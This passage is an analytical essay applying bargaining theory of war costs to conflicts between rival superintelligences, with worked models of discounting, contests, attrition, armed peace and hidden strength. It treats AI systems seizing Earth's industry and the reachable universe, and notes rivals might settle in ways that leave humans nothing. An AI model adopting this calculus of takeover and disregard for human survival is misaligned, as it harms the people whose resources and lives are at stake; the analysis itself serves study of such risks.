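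The faster the winner can rebuild, the less the destruction matters. If AI-run industry can double in size every year, a war that destroys half of it sets the winner back one year, and a war that destroys 99.9 per cent sets it back about ten, because ten doublings multiply what is left by about a thousand. Physical damage then amounts to a delay, and how much it matters depends on how much the winner minds waiting.

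### Rivals who discount the future

A rival that discounts the future values resources less the later it gets them. If it discounts continuously at a rate r, a war that postpones the use of all the stakes by T years costs it

1 − e<sup>−rT</sup>.

At 5 per cent a year, a two-year delay costs about 9.5 per cent of the stakes, even if the war damages nothing. Other rates and lengths give the following losses:

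| Length of delay | 1% a year | 5% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Two years | 2.0% | 9.5% | 33% |
| Ten years | 9.5% | 39% | 86% |

The loss from delay depends only on the discount rate multiplied by the length of the war, so one rival loses as much in a two-year war as another with one-fifth the discount rate loses in a ten-year war.

The losses would be lower if part of the stakes stayed in use. Suppose the stakes yield a steady income, and the rivals lose only a quarter of it during a two-year war because the rest of their industry keeps working. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, this reduces the value of the stakes by 2.4 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent if all the income stopped.

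Discounting also affects the size of the stakes. At 5 per cent a year, half the value of a steady income comes in the first 14 years, and anything that arrives after a thousand years is worth less than one part in 10<sup>21</sup> of what it would be worth today. A rival that discounts at this rate has almost no interest in other galaxies. Almost all the resources that matter to it are on or near Earth, so damage to Earth's industry is a large loss to it.

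A superintelligence might discount the future by the time it experiences rather than by calendar time. If it thought a thousand times faster than a human and discounted at 5 per cent per experienced year, a two-week war would feel like 38 years and would reduce the value of the stakes to it by 85 per cent. It would have a very strong reason to settle quickly. It would also care little about anything that took years to build, so it might be fighting over little more than the computers already running. There is no particular reason to expect a superintelligence to discount this way, but the example shows how much d depends on an easily overlooked assumption.

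### Rivals who want the reachable universe

A rival that does not discount the future at all could have much larger stakes. Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) calculates how much of the universe a civilisation starting from Earth could ever affect. The region has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. It shrinks every year because the accelerating expansion of space carries galaxies permanently out of reach.

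The radius shrinks by about one light year a year. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the share of the volume lost each year is about three times 1/16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion. A war that held up expansion for a thousand years would therefore cost

1,000 / 5,000,000,000 = 0.0000002,

or two parts in ten million. That is still about 3,000 galaxies, since Ord puts the loss at three a year. But a risk-neutral rival compares the loss with the 20 billion galaxies it is fighting for.

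Longer delays cost more, but d stays small for a very long time:

| Delay before expansion | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.00002% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |

The first row comes from the calculation above, and the others are Ord's figures. The proportions are nearly the same for spacecraft at any speed from 2 to 100 per cent of the speed of light. They are based on the assumption that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, as the leading cosmological model predicts. Ord warns that some evidence casts doubt on this model, and that a substantially different one would require a new analysis.

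In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies could lose 10<sup>29</sup> potential human lives, if computers could simulate them. Even so, he argued that cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. This implies that delay loses less than one part in a billion a year. Ord's later figure, reached by a different method, is about a fifth of that limit.

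Bostrom was writing about what utilitarians should do, but the arithmetic applies to any agent that values resources linearly and does not discount the future. At Ord's rate, an increase of one percentage point in the chance of winning is worth a delay of about 50 million years. Fighting for another million years would therefore be well worth it for A if doing so raised its chance of victory from 50 to 51 per cent.

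Destroyed assets matter even less than delay. Ord estimates that the Sun gives out about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts and all the galaxies within reach give out about 4 × 10<sup>46</sup>. A war that used up the whole Solar System would destroy about one part in 10<sup>20</sup> of the reachable energy supply, provided the winner could still leave, and one that used up the entire Milky Way would destroy one part in a billion.

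These shares would be larger if spacecraft were slow. If they could travel at no more than a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach only a thousandth as much matter, and the Milky Way would be a millionth of the stakes.

Tomasik suggests that the easiest time for factions to divide the universe is before the first probes leave. A war at that point would also destroy the smallest share of the universe, because everything the rivals could destroy would still be in one small place. Once they had settled a million galaxies each, a war could destroy far more.

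A damaged winner might send out slower ships, which would be a serious loss. The volume a fleet can reach is proportional to the cube of its speed, so a fleet that is 1 per cent slower reaches about 3 per cent less. But a patient winner would repair everything before leaving. Ord points out that a year's wait is worthwhile if it makes the ships faster by even one part in 5 billion.

The basic model assumes that somebody wins, and this assumption matters far more here than the length of the war. If a war has a chance q of leaving nobody able to expand, d is at least q. A one-in-a-thousand chance of mutual ruin would add 5,000 times as much to d as a thousand-year delay. For patient rivals, estimating d therefore mostly means estimating q.

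The probability q might be very low. A superintelligence could keep backups in many places, and the winner would need only one surviving copy and enough industry to start again. But each side would have reason to find and destroy the other's backups, and they might use weapons that nobody has thought of yet. We can't tell from past human wars whether q would be one in ten or one in a million.

### Would larger stakes make them fight harder?

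The estimates so far treat the intensity of the war as fixed, but the rivals would choose how hard to fight. They would presumably fight harder for a universe than for an oilfield. If effort grows in proportion to the stakes, larger stakes do not reduce d.

The standard model comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If A spends a and B spends b, both measured as shares of the stakes, then

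p = a / (a + b).

Both sides lose what they spend, whoever wins. A's average payoff from war is therefore

a / (a + b) − a.

A keeps spending until the last unit of effort adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings. Setting the derivative to zero gives

b / (a + b)² = 1.

By the same reasoning, B spends until a / (a + b)² = 1. Both conditions can hold only if a = b. Substituting a for b gives 1 / (4a) = 1, so a = 1/4. Each side spends a quarter of the prize, and together they spend half.

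In this model d is 0.5. War is worth 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 to each side, so the bargaining range runs from 0.25 to 0.75. d doesn't depend on the size of the prize, so two equal rivals waste half of what they fight over, whether it is a province or a billion galaxies. This is the best reason to doubt that a war for the universe would have a tiny d.

In this model, d stays the same even if the winner can reuse most of the equipment, as it could with computers. If half the equipment on both sides survives and the winner keeps it, a given effort wastes half as much. Each side therefore commits twice as much, and the total waste is still half the prize.

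The result depends on how strongly effort affects who wins. In a more general version of the contest, A's chance of winning is a<sup>m</sup> / (a<sup>m</sup> + b<sup>m</sup>), where m measures how much a lead in effort matters. For m up to 2, two equal rivals waste m/2 of the prize. They waste 5 per cent of it if m is 0.1, which makes the outcome mostly luck, and all of it if m is 2.

Rivals also waste less when they are unequal. Suppose A uses its resources better, so that each unit of its effort counts as much as several of B's. A and B still spend the same amount as each other, and together they waste 2p(1 − p) of the prize, where p is A's chance of winning. That is half the prize at even odds, 18 per cent of it when A has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and about 2 per cent when A has a 99 per cent chance. This fits Goldstein's reason for leaving vastly unequal rivals out of his argument.

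Effort put into the contest adds to d only if it comes after talks fail. In the models of arming that Baliga and Sjöström survey, each side buys weapons before it negotiates, because a stronger side gets a better deal. The result is a costly arms race without a war. The money spent on these weapons does not count towards d, because a settlement would not bring it back.

Patient rivals on Earth are limited mainly by their budget, since a quarter of the universe is far more than either of them owns. If each controls at most half the Solar System, together they can spend at most about one part in 10<sup>20</sup> of the prize, going by Ord's figures for energy. They would spend all of it, because every extra unit of effort would be worth far more than the resources it used, but d would still be tiny.

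So the objection from rising effort is strong when the rivals already own most of what they are fighting over, such as Earth's industry or galaxies they have already settled. It is weak for a war over a universe that neither has reached, unless the war can use up something other than the resources they hold.

### Long wars of attrition

Superintelligences could lose time to a war. In the standard model of a war of attrition, neither side can defeat the other. Each side suffers a loss for every year it holds out, and the first to give up loses everything.

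If each side loses the equivalent of a share k of the prize every year it holds out, then in the symmetric equilibrium each has a chance k of giving up in any given year. This makes the other side's chance of winning that year worth exactly what it loses by staying in the war. The chance that one of them gives up is about 2k a year, so the war lasts 1/(2k) years on average. Each side's losses therefore average half the value of the prize, and their combined losses average its full value.

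Reducing each year's losses does not reduce the total, because the war lasts longer. If each side lost the equivalent of one part in 5 billion of the prize per year of fighting, the average war would last 2.5 billion years.

If delay were the only loss from war, the outcome could be even worse. Neither side would have a reason to surrender and get nothing while it still had some chance of winning a prize that had hardly shrunk. In principle, they could hold out until only the 55 galaxies of our local group remained within reach, about 150 billion years from now.

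Two superintelligences seem very unlikely to do this. The model lets them only fight on or surrender completely, but in practice they could negotiate in any year with almost the whole prize still intact. A very long war would need an obstacle to agreement that lasted as long. The budget limit may also apply, because a war of attrition uses up energy and equipment as well as time. But the model does show that a small loss per year doesn't guarantee a small d unless something ends the war.

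### Attack and defence in space

A stalemate is more likely when defenders have the advantage. Writers on space warfare disagree about whether defenders would have it, partly because they have different distances in mind.

In *Offensive Dominance in Space*, Goodman argues that advances in weapons, in moving and supplying spacecraft, and in tracking objects favour attackers in Earth orbit. He thinks this advantage makes conflict more likely, but that the US Space Force could offset it by concentrating on defensive technology and tactics. A writer in The Space Review disagrees, relying on the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who held that defence is the stronger form of fighting.

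Clausewitz's principle came from wars on land, so applying it to satellites requires a separate argument. If Goodman is right, a war for control of Earth and its orbit could be short, because the side that gained an early advantage could press it. A short war would limit the losses from delay, but it could still be very destructive.

Between galaxies, the case for defence is more physical. A post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), quotes the argument that an attacker can use equipment in its own galaxy to launch an invasion ship at close to the speed of light, but can't count on finding equipment at the other end to slow it down. The ship must therefore carry its own braking fuel, which the attacker also has to accelerate.

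If braking takes nine tonnes of fuel for every tonne that arrives, the launch needs ten times as much energy as it would for a missile that doesn't have to stop. Ord points out that the expansion of space gradually slows a coasting ship, so a ship on a long enough journey needs less fuel to stop, but relying on this could cut its range by as much as half.

The need to brake protects a galaxy from capture but not from destruction, since an attacker that only wanted to wreck its rival's settlements could send missiles and save the fuel needed to slow down. A war between settled galaxies might therefore destroy a lot and transfer very little, which would mean a high d and a poor return for the attacker. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, which considers a universe in which friendly and hostile AIs hold different galaxies, cautions that its author is not a physicist and could easily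 be wrong about specific points.

Distance would also make such a war slow. Our local supercluster is 110 million light years across, so even a fleet travelling at almost the speed of light would take 110 million years to cross it. If both sides stopped expanding for that long, about 2 per cent of the reachable galaxies would move out of reach at Ord's rate. But they would have no obvious reason to stop, since new galaxies would be useful for the war as well as after it.

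An attacker might also face more than one enemy. A Nautilus article about alien warfare suggests that neighbouring civilisations might see an act of aggression and join the battle. That would increase the attacker's losses, but only if there were other powers close enough to notice.

### Estimates of d by case

A tiny d is most plausible in a war between patient rivals who have not yet left the Solar System. The resources they could destroy or use up in fighting are small compared with what they are fighting over, and a delay of centuries would barely reduce its value to them. Their d could still be large if the war might ruin both of them or turn into a stalemate. For rivals who want Earth's industry soon, d is small only if the war is quick and the winner captures most of the machines undamaged, and the war could plausibly be longer or more destructive than that.

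The values below are illustrative. They follow from the stated assumptions and are not forecasts.

| Case | Assumptions | d |
|---|---|---|
| Average war between states | Output 10% lower for ten years, discounted at 5% a year; military spending left out | 0.04 |
| Earth, quick capture | 5% of the stakes wrecked, 2% of the rest spent on fighting | 0.07 |
| Earth, long war against data centres and power stations | Half wrecked, 20% of the rest spent on fighting | 0.60 |
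| Discounting rivals, delay only | 5% a year, two-year delay | 0.095 |
| Discounting rivals, delay and damage | The same delay, with 20% wrecked and 10% of the rest spent on fighting | 0.35 |
| Patient rivals, certain winner | Expansion delayed by a thousand years | 0.0000002 |
| Patient rivals, possible mutual ruin | The same delay, with a 1% chance that nobody can expand afterwards | 0.01 |
| Tullock contest, equal rivals | Effort grows with the stakes and no budget limit applies | 0.50 |
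| Tullock contest, unequal rivals | The same contest, with a 99% chance that A wins | 0.02 |
| War of attrition | Neither side can win by force or negotiate | About 1 on average |

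## What is left of the range as the costs approach zero?

Fearon's result holds for any positive cost, whether war would destroy half of the stakes or two parts in ten million. But a tiny cost leaves very little room for settlement. If A has a 60 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy a fraction d of the stakes, the range for A's share runs from 0.54 to 0.64 when d is 0.1, from 0.594 to 0.604 when d is 0.01, and from 0.5999994 to 0.6000004 when d is one in a million.

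### When war destroys nothing

At d = 0 the two limits meet at 0.6, A's chance of winning. Both sides value this division exactly as much as war, so neither would gain by attacking. A settlement is therefore still possible when war has no costs, but it must give A exactly 0.6 of the stakes. If a treaty gave A 0.59, A would do better on average by fighting, and if it gave A 0.61, B would.

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* discusses conflict between artificial general intelligences, AI systems with a broad range of human-level abilities. It calls a conflict costly if every party would have preferred some other outcome. A war with d = 0 is not costly in this sense, because the winner gets everything and could not have done better.

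Clifton thinks literally costless conflict is quite unlikely, and gives examples that involve unusual preferences. A purely spiteful agent acts as though its goal were to minimise what the other side gets. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept any settlement but its own favourite. For risk-neutral rivals with neither trait, war would be costless only if it broke nothing, used no energy and took no time, which seems hardly more likely.

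According to Clifton, milder forms of such preferences also matter, because they shrink the range and so make every other obstacle to peace worse. Suppose each rival counts every unit its opponent holds as a loss of s units to itself. The width of the range is then

d(1 − s) / (1 + s).

The range is a third as wide as the destroyed share if s is 0.5, and it disappears if s is 1, as it did for rivals who cared only about their lead over each other.

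### How much disagreement can the costs absorb?

Elementary arithmetic on the basic model gives a test of how far the two sides' claims can exceed what there is to divide. The test does not come from the published literature in this form, but some published results closely resemble it.

Suppose A bargains as though its chance of winning were p<sub>A</sub>, and B as though its own were p<sub>B</sub>. The two chances add up to 1 + ε, where ε is the excess. A insists on at least p<sub>A</sub>(1 − d) of the stakes and B on at least p<sub>B</sub>(1 − d). A settlement can satisfy both only if these demands add up to no more than 1:

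(1 + ε)(1 − d) ≤ 1.

Rearranging gives

ε ≤ d / (1 − d).

The last column of the table shows what this means for two rivals who are equally confident of winning.

| Destroyed share (d) | Largest excess that leaves a deal (ε) | Highest chance each side can give itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 62.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 50.505% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 50.00005% |

If war would destroy half the stakes, a deal exists even when each side is certain of victory. But when war would destroy only a millionth of them, a deal requires the rivals to agree almost perfectly on each side's chance of winning.

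The estimates don't have to be accurate, though. If A's true chance of winning is 30 per cent but both sides think it is 70 per cent, ε is zero and they can agree to give A 0.7 of the stakes. Pessimism on both sides even helps, because if each side gives itself only a 45 per cent chance, each will accept 45 per cent of the stakes, which leaves a tenth to bargain over even when war would destroy nothing.

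Small differences in taste also leave room for settlement. In the earlier example, A put 51 per cent of the total value on planets and B put 51 per cent on stars, so a trade gave each side 0.51. Even if war destroyed nothing (d = 0), they could still settle if each thought it had a 51 per cent chance of winning. That is far more disagreement than rivals with identical tastes could have and still settle when war would destroy a millionth of the stakes.

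The test shows only whether agreement is possible, so rivals who pass it may still fail to agree. For instance, they might commit to incompatible demands, which is easier when the range is narrow.

Powell derives a more general condition for rivals who know each other's strength but can't bind themselves to future divisions. Bargaining fails when the balance of power is about to shift by more than the surplus from peace. In one application, A's chance of winning will rise by Δ in the next period. For very patient rivals, war follows if

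Δ(1 − d) > d,

which is the test above with Δ in place of ε. What B could secure by fighting now and what A could secure by fighting later add up to more than there is to divide. Powell finds the same threshold for the advantage of striking first. The ε test also covers rivals who simply disagree about their chances, whom his models leave out.

Powell also shows how the relative cost of war can disappear in a later model of Fearon's, where two states bargain over territory that affects who would win a war, such as a mountain pass. The territory yields benefits in every period, and each state bears a fixed cost if they fight. As the states become more patient, the fixed cost becomes negligible relative to the total value of those benefits. Any sudden jump in military power, however small, can then cause a war. If fighting instead destroys a fixed fraction d of the benefits, and the satisfied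 state makes the offers, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to cause a war.

A result with the same form applies when each side knows its own strength but not the other's. Liu (2021), in *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining*, asks whether any procedure, even one run by a powerful mediator, could guarantee peace. If a procedure rules out war, a weak side can safely pretend to be strong, so every version of that side must receive at least what the strongest would demand. A procedure can therefore guarantee peace only if the payoffs that the strongest version of A and the strongest version of B expect from war add up to no more than 1.

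### Cheap wars and large stakes

A small d can mean that the war is cheap or that the stakes are huge. Disagreement about the odds is equally harmful in both cases, because it does not shrink as the stakes grow. In the earlier example, where war destroys a billion dollars' worth of equipment, no amount of confidence rules out a deal over the two-billion-dollar oilfield. If the prize is worth a trillion dollars, an excess of about a tenth of a percentage point is enough to eliminate the range.

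Other obstacles to settlement do shrink relative to larger stakes. But if negotiating costs $100 million and the war would destroy $1 billion, the rivals save $900 million by settling, whether they want an oilfield or a trillion dollars. A fixed cost of making peace therefore matters mainly when the war itself would be cheap.

Suppose negotiating a treaty and checking that both sides keep it would use up a share k of the stakes. Settling then saves only d − k. If k is greater than d, no treaty can leave both sides better off than war, even if they agree about the odds and trust each other completely.

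For superintelligences, k might be larger than it first appears. Clifton suggests that a complex AI civilisation's willingness to fight may depend on facts that nobody can summarise briefly. Its rival might have to run resource-intensive simulations of what it would do in many situations. If both sides discount the future at 5 per cent a year and devote 1 per cent of their resources to such simulations for a year, they lose about 0.05 per cent of the total value. This is negligible compared with the loss from a war that destroyed data centres, but it could be more than the loss from a cyberattack that succeeded within hours.

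The rivals could skip the simulations, which would reduce ε, and make a rough deal instead, but a rough deal needs a wide range. When d is very small, the simulations needed for a precise deal may use more resources than the deal would save.

Even if k is smaller than d, one side may refuse to pay its share. Suppose d is 0.01, each side must spend 0.002 before talks can begin, and B then makes a final offer. B will offer A only what A expects from war, so attending the talks would leave A 0.002 worse off than fighting. B could persuade A to attend by paying A's 0.002 in advance, and would still gain 0.006 compared with war.

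A war for the reachable universe is less affected by this problem. Patient rivals would lose about as much from a thousand years of talks as from a war that delayed them by a thousand years, but it is hard to see why superintelligences would need to talk for that long.

### Stakes that come in large pieces

In the basic model, A's share can take any value, but real stakes may come in indivisible units. If each unit is worth a share g of the whole and g is larger than d, the entire range can fall between two possible divisions.

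Suppose A and B want ten data centres of equal value, each of which only one side can control. Fighting would destroy 4 per cent of the total value. If A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, both sides prefer a settlement to fighting when A's share is between 0.576 and 0.616, so they can agree to give A six data centres. If A's chance is 55 per cent, the range is 0.528 to 0.568, and no division of the data centres falls inside it, because A would rather fight than accept five and B would rather fight than concede six.

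When g is larger than d and A's chance of winning is equally likely to take any value, the probability that some division works is roughly d/g. That is about 40 per cent in this example, and it would be 1 per cent if d were 0.001.

The rivals could get round this by dividing the computing time in the tenth data centre, or one could compensate the other with energy or materials. They could also draw lots for the data centre, if the loser would honour the result. Coarse units are therefore a serious obstacle only if the rivals have nothing smaller to trade.

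Large stakes again make settlement easier. If rivals want the reachable universe and war would delay their expansion by a thousand years, the range of divisions they prefer to war is about 3,000 galaxies wide. That is a tiny fraction of what is at stake, but they could find a division within it even if they could only divide the universe into whole galaxies.

### The cost of an armed peace

So far, peace has cost nothing once the rivals have agreed to it. Powell adds the cost of deterrence in a model of two states that divide their resources between weapons and consumption. Let m be the share of their combined resources that they spend on deterrence in every period. Peace leaves them 1 − m to enjoy, while victory in war leaves the winner 1 − d and no rival to deter. For very patient states, at least one side prefers war if

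d < m + (1 − d)ε.

Here ε is the same excess as before: how much higher A's chance of winning is if A rearms and attacks than if B does. If this advantage is negligible, at least one side prefers war whenever the arms bill is larger than the destroyed share.

The surplus from peace is therefore d − m. Suppose the rivals are evenly matched and spend 3 per cent of their resources on deterring each other (m = 0.03). An armed peace is then worth 0.485 to each side. If war would destroy a tenth of the stakes (d = 0.1), it is worth only 0.45 to each, so both prefer peace. If war would destroy only 1 per cent (d = 0.01), it is worth 0.495, and both prefer war. No redistribution can then make peace better for both sides, because there is less to share in peace than after a war.

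Powell illustrates the problem with a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state. Eisenhower apparently believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he worried that the expense, if it continued indefinitely, would drive the country to war or into some form of dictatorship. In that case, he thought, Americans might have to consider whether they owed it to future generations to start the war at the best moment.

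Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) argue in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* that the rewards of war can compound when doing better than an opponent today means doing better tomorrow. A side that settles shares today's prize but gives up the chance of a permanent advantage. This should matter a great deal to patient rivals, who care as much about the distant future as about the present.

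Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, applies the idea to the Iraq War of 2003. After the Gulf War, the United States contained Iraq with sanctions, no-fly zones, weapons inspections and forces stationed nearby. In Coe's model, containment makes Iraq less likely to get nuclear weapons but imposes a cost on both countries in every period. War breaks out if they come to believe containment costs more than fighting. Coe built the model to fit this case, so it is better evidence that a costly peace can cause a war than that it often does.

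Coe and Dalton (2023) estimate that from 1960 to 2008 arming cost humanity at least three times as much as war did. Wars were rare, but almost every state maintained armed forces almost all the time. The estimate is a worldwide total, so it doesn't show that any two countries would have saved money by fighting each other. Some of the weapons may have prevented wars that would have cost far more.

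An armed peace can also raise its own cost. When A spends more on weapons, it has less left for everything else, so peace is worth less to A. B then needs more weapons to deter A, and buying them makes peace worth less to B.

According to *The Costs of Conflict*, the idea that expensive arms make fighting more likely is sensible but incomplete. It works in models where the size of the arsenals doesn't affect how much a war destroys. If larger arsenals also made war more destructive, d would rise along with m, and the surplus could grow even as the rivals spent more.

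Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, finds that once attackers have the advantage, increasing it further tends to make wars shorter, more decisive and less costly for those who fight them. States that discount the future also spend less on arms during such wars. But a greater advantage from attacking means a higher ε. Weapons that favour the attacker could therefore both reduce the margin for a settlement and increase the excess that the margin has to cover.

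Both rivals would gain by disarming together, so something must keep them from doing it. Coe argues that peace is expensive for the same two reasons that wars happen, private information and the inability to commit. Powell also treats the cost of deterrence as a commitment problem. Arms spending therefore results partly from the rivals' distrust of each other, unlike the cost of negotiation or the size of a data centre. If superintelligences could cheaply prove that they had disarmed, m might be close to zero.

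Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021) study when peace can hold without any weapons. In their model, two risk-neutral sides know everything relevant about each other and can talk before they act. They then choose simultaneously how much to arm and whether to declare war. An unarmed peace saves all spending on arms, but it leaves each side facing an undefended opponent, so it lasts only if neither gains by secretly arming and attacking.

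For patient superintelligences, even a little defence spending could cost more than an early war if it continued for ever. A war that delayed expansion by a thousand years would cost them about two parts in ten million of their resources. If peace required them to spend a millionth of their resources on defence for ever, it would cost five times as much. They would then have a reason to fight before leaving the Solar System, while one of them could still eliminate the other.

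This argument holds only if the war is very safe as well as light on resources. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the war left nobody able to expand would be an expected loss a thousand times as large as that spending on arms. And if distance makes settled galaxies hard to capture, the rivals may need hardly any weapons once they have spread out.

In Coe's account, peace has other costs besides weapons. Outsiders may impose sanctions until one side gives way, and a side that has to pay tribute may produce less because it keeps less of what it makes. Coe uses this loss of production to explain the American War of Independence. Two superintelligences could avoid the loss by dividing assets once instead of having one side hand over part of its output each year.

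The ε test can include both expenses of peace. If negotiation uses up a share k and deterrence a share m, a settlement exists only if

ε ≤ (d − k − m) / (1 − d).

If d is 0.05 and k and m are both zero, a settlement is possible as long as the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 1.053. If k is 0.01 and m is 0.02, with d unchanged, that limit falls to 1.021.

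### Costs that fall on others

The bargaining range depends only on the losses that affect whoever decides to fight. Rivals might therefore have a narrow range even if their war would be very destructive.

Some of the costs of a war may fall on people on a leader's own side rather than on the leader. Liu uses the term political bias for the difference between what leaders and citizens get from a war, an idea the economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli developed earlier. A leader with a low bias parameter feels only a fraction of the costs. If leaders on both sides feel a tenth of the costs and decide alone, the range shrinks to a tenth of its full width. If citizens feel the full costs and have an equal say, the range is 55 per cent of its full width.

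Leaders who gain from war may have no reason to settle, whereas those who only escape most of its costs still have some. Powell gives the example of a faction that would be more likely to stay in power after a victory than after a settlement. The faction in power keeps four-fifths of the country's resources, and the faction out of power gets the rest. Suppose the ruling faction has a 60 per cent chance of staying in power after a settlement and an 80 per cent chance after a victory, and the country has an even chance of winning.

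The faction then demands as much as a unitary country would if it had a 61 per cent chance of winning. Its interest in power has the same effect as an ε of about 0.107, so no deal exists if d is less than about 0.097. The same arithmetic would apply to a superintelligence whose subsystems competed for control.

Humans might lose far more from a war than either side does. Clifton points out that a conflict that is costly by human standards might not be costly by the AIs'. The loss of the whole Solar System would deprive humanity of its only home, but two patient superintelligences might consider it negligible.

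Coe argues that some wars caused by an expensive peace may be in the interests of those who fight them, and possibly of the whole world. A benefit to the whole world is much less plausible when superintelligences fight where billions of people live. We cannot infer from the size of d how many of those people would survive.

Even a slight concern for humans could widen the bargaining range. Suppose A values humanity's survival at one-millionth of the stakes, and war has an even chance of killing everyone. If a settlement would keep humans safe, this concern lowers the value of war to A by five ten-millionths of the stakes. That would more than triple the range if the only other cost of war were a thousand-year delay.

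People could also try to pay the rivals to keep the peace. Liu leaves out mediators who subsidise a settlement, because the payments could be too large to be politically feasible. The payments might be affordable when both d and ε are small. If d is 0.01 and ε is 0.02, the rivals' demands exceed the stakes by just under 1 per cent, or $9.8 billion if the stakes are worth a trillion dollars. But people would need to control something worth that much, and the rivals might be able to take it without keeping the peace.

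A settlement between A and B might not help humans either. On Earth, the stakes could include the land, energy and industry that people depend on. If people have no power to resist, A and B can reach a deal that leaves humans with nothing.

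## How does hidden strength lead to war when fighting is cheap?

If A has a secret weapon, it can rightly expect to win more often than B thinks it will. Together, the two sides may then claim more than there is to divide, as in the ε test, even though neither has reasoned badly. A rival can also hide how much a war would cost it, but when fighting is cheap, this does far less harm than hiding its strength.

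### Gambling on a low offer

Suppose B makes a single offer, and A must accept it or fight. A knows whether it is strong, with a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 40 per cent chance. B knows only that the two are equally likely.

If war would destroy a fifth of the stakes (d = 0.2), a strong A expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from fighting and a weak A expects 0.32. B can offer 0.48, which A will accept in either case, and keep 0.52. Or it can offer 0.32, which only a weak A will accept. B then keeps 0.68 if A is weak, but if A is strong, B fights and expects 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The low offer brings B 0.50 on average, less than 0.52, so B offers 0.48 and there is no war.

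If war would destroy only a hundredth of the stakes, the generous offer is 0.594, which leaves B with 0.406. The low offer is 0.396. If A is weak, it accepts and B keeps 0.604. If A is strong, it fights and B expects 0.396 from the war. B therefore still gets 0.50 on average from the low offer. This is now much better for B than the generous offer, so B makes the low offer and war follows half the time.

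Economists call this kind of offer screening, because A's answer separates the strong from the weak. If q is the probability that A is strong, B gambles on the low offer when

(1 − q)(0.2)(1 − d) > qd.

The left side is what B saves by not offering a weak A more than the minimum it would accept, and the right side is what B loses by fighting a strong A. As d shrinks, the saving stays close to its full size while the loss approaches zero. With q = 0.5, the two sides are equal when d is 1/6.

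| Destroyed share (d) | B's payoff, generous offer | B's average payoff, low offer | Chance of war | Average share destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.520 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.17 | 0.502 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.16 | 0.496 | 0.500 | 50% | 0.080 |
| 0.05 | 0.430 | 0.500 | 50% | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 0.406 | 0.500 | 50% | 0.005 |
| 0.000001 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 50% | 0.0000005 |

The last column is the chance of war multiplied by d. It is highest just below d = 1/6, where B's gamble destroys a twelfth of the stakes on average, and falls towards zero as d shrinks further. A lower d therefore makes war more likely but reduces the rivals' expected losses. Other people living where they fight may face the higher chance of war without any reduction in their own losses.

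The chance of war jumps from zero to 50 per cent because A has only two possible strengths. If A's chance of winning could be anything from 40 to 60 per cent, with every value equally likely, war would still become possible once d fell below 1/6, but its probability would rise gradually, to 44 per cent at d = 0.1 and 95 per cent at d = 0.01, approaching certainty as d approached zero. B's best offer would be 0.4(1 − d) + d, the most it would concede to the weakest possible A. When d is close to zero, this offer is barely more than the weakest A would accept, so nearly every stronger A refuses it.

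The more confident B is that A is strong, the lower d must fall before B gambles on a smaller offer, and the more likely that gamble is to end in war. If B is 90 per cent sure that A is strong, it keeps making the generous offer until d falls to about 0.02. Below that, it gambles, and the chance of war is 90 per cent.

Whether B gambles also depends on how much stronger A might be. When A is equally likely to be strong or weak, B gambles if strength adds more than d/(1 − d) to A's chance of winning, which is the limit from the ε test. Taylor (2024), in *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, finds a similar pattern for a government that must divide resources with an opposing group of uncertain military power. The government chooses a division that guarantees peace when the uncertainty is low, and risks war when it is high.

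In this example, B would make the generous offer if both sides were risk-averse with square-root utility, even if war destroyed nothing. A strong A would then accept 0.36 of the stakes and a weak A 0.16. The generous offer would leave B with 0.64, which it values at 0.8. The low offer would leave B with 0.84 if A were weak, which B values at 0.92, but lead to war if A were strong, which B values at only 0.4. The average is 0.66, less than the 0.8 from the generous offer.

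### Hidden costs do less harm

Fearon also analyses the case where a rival hides its costs. In his model the roles are reversed, so A makes the demand and B decides whether to fight. Both know A's chance of winning, p, but only B knows what war would cost B.

Suppose B's cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to a maximum C, and A's own cost is C/2. A demands its fair share p plus something extra, y. B fights if its cost is less than y, which has a probability of y/C. Compared with simply taking p, A therefore gains

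(1 − y/C)y − (y/C)(C/2)

on average. This is greatest when y = C/4, so the chance of war is 25 per cent.

C cancels out of that answer. A demands an extra 0.025 if the highest cost B could have is a tenth of the stakes, and an extra 0.000025 if it is a ten-thousandth, but the chance of war is 25 per cent in both cases. That chance depends on how A's cost compares with B's. It would be 50 per cent if A's cost were zero. If A's cost were as high as C, A would demand nothing extra and there would be no war.

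If the secret is about the costs of war, A can never extract more from B than B would lose by fighting, so A's temptation to demand more shrinks as both sides' costs fall together. But a secret about strength changes what each side can expect to win, by an amount that does not shrink as costs fall.

Hidden costs are also easier to deal with than hidden strength. Baliga and Sjöström, drawing on work by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, point out that if everyone knows p, a mediator can propose to give A a share p of the prize. Each side prefers this to war whatever its costs, so both accept. The same proposal works if the two sides have private information about the value of the prize, as when each has its own estimate of how much oil lies under a disputed field.

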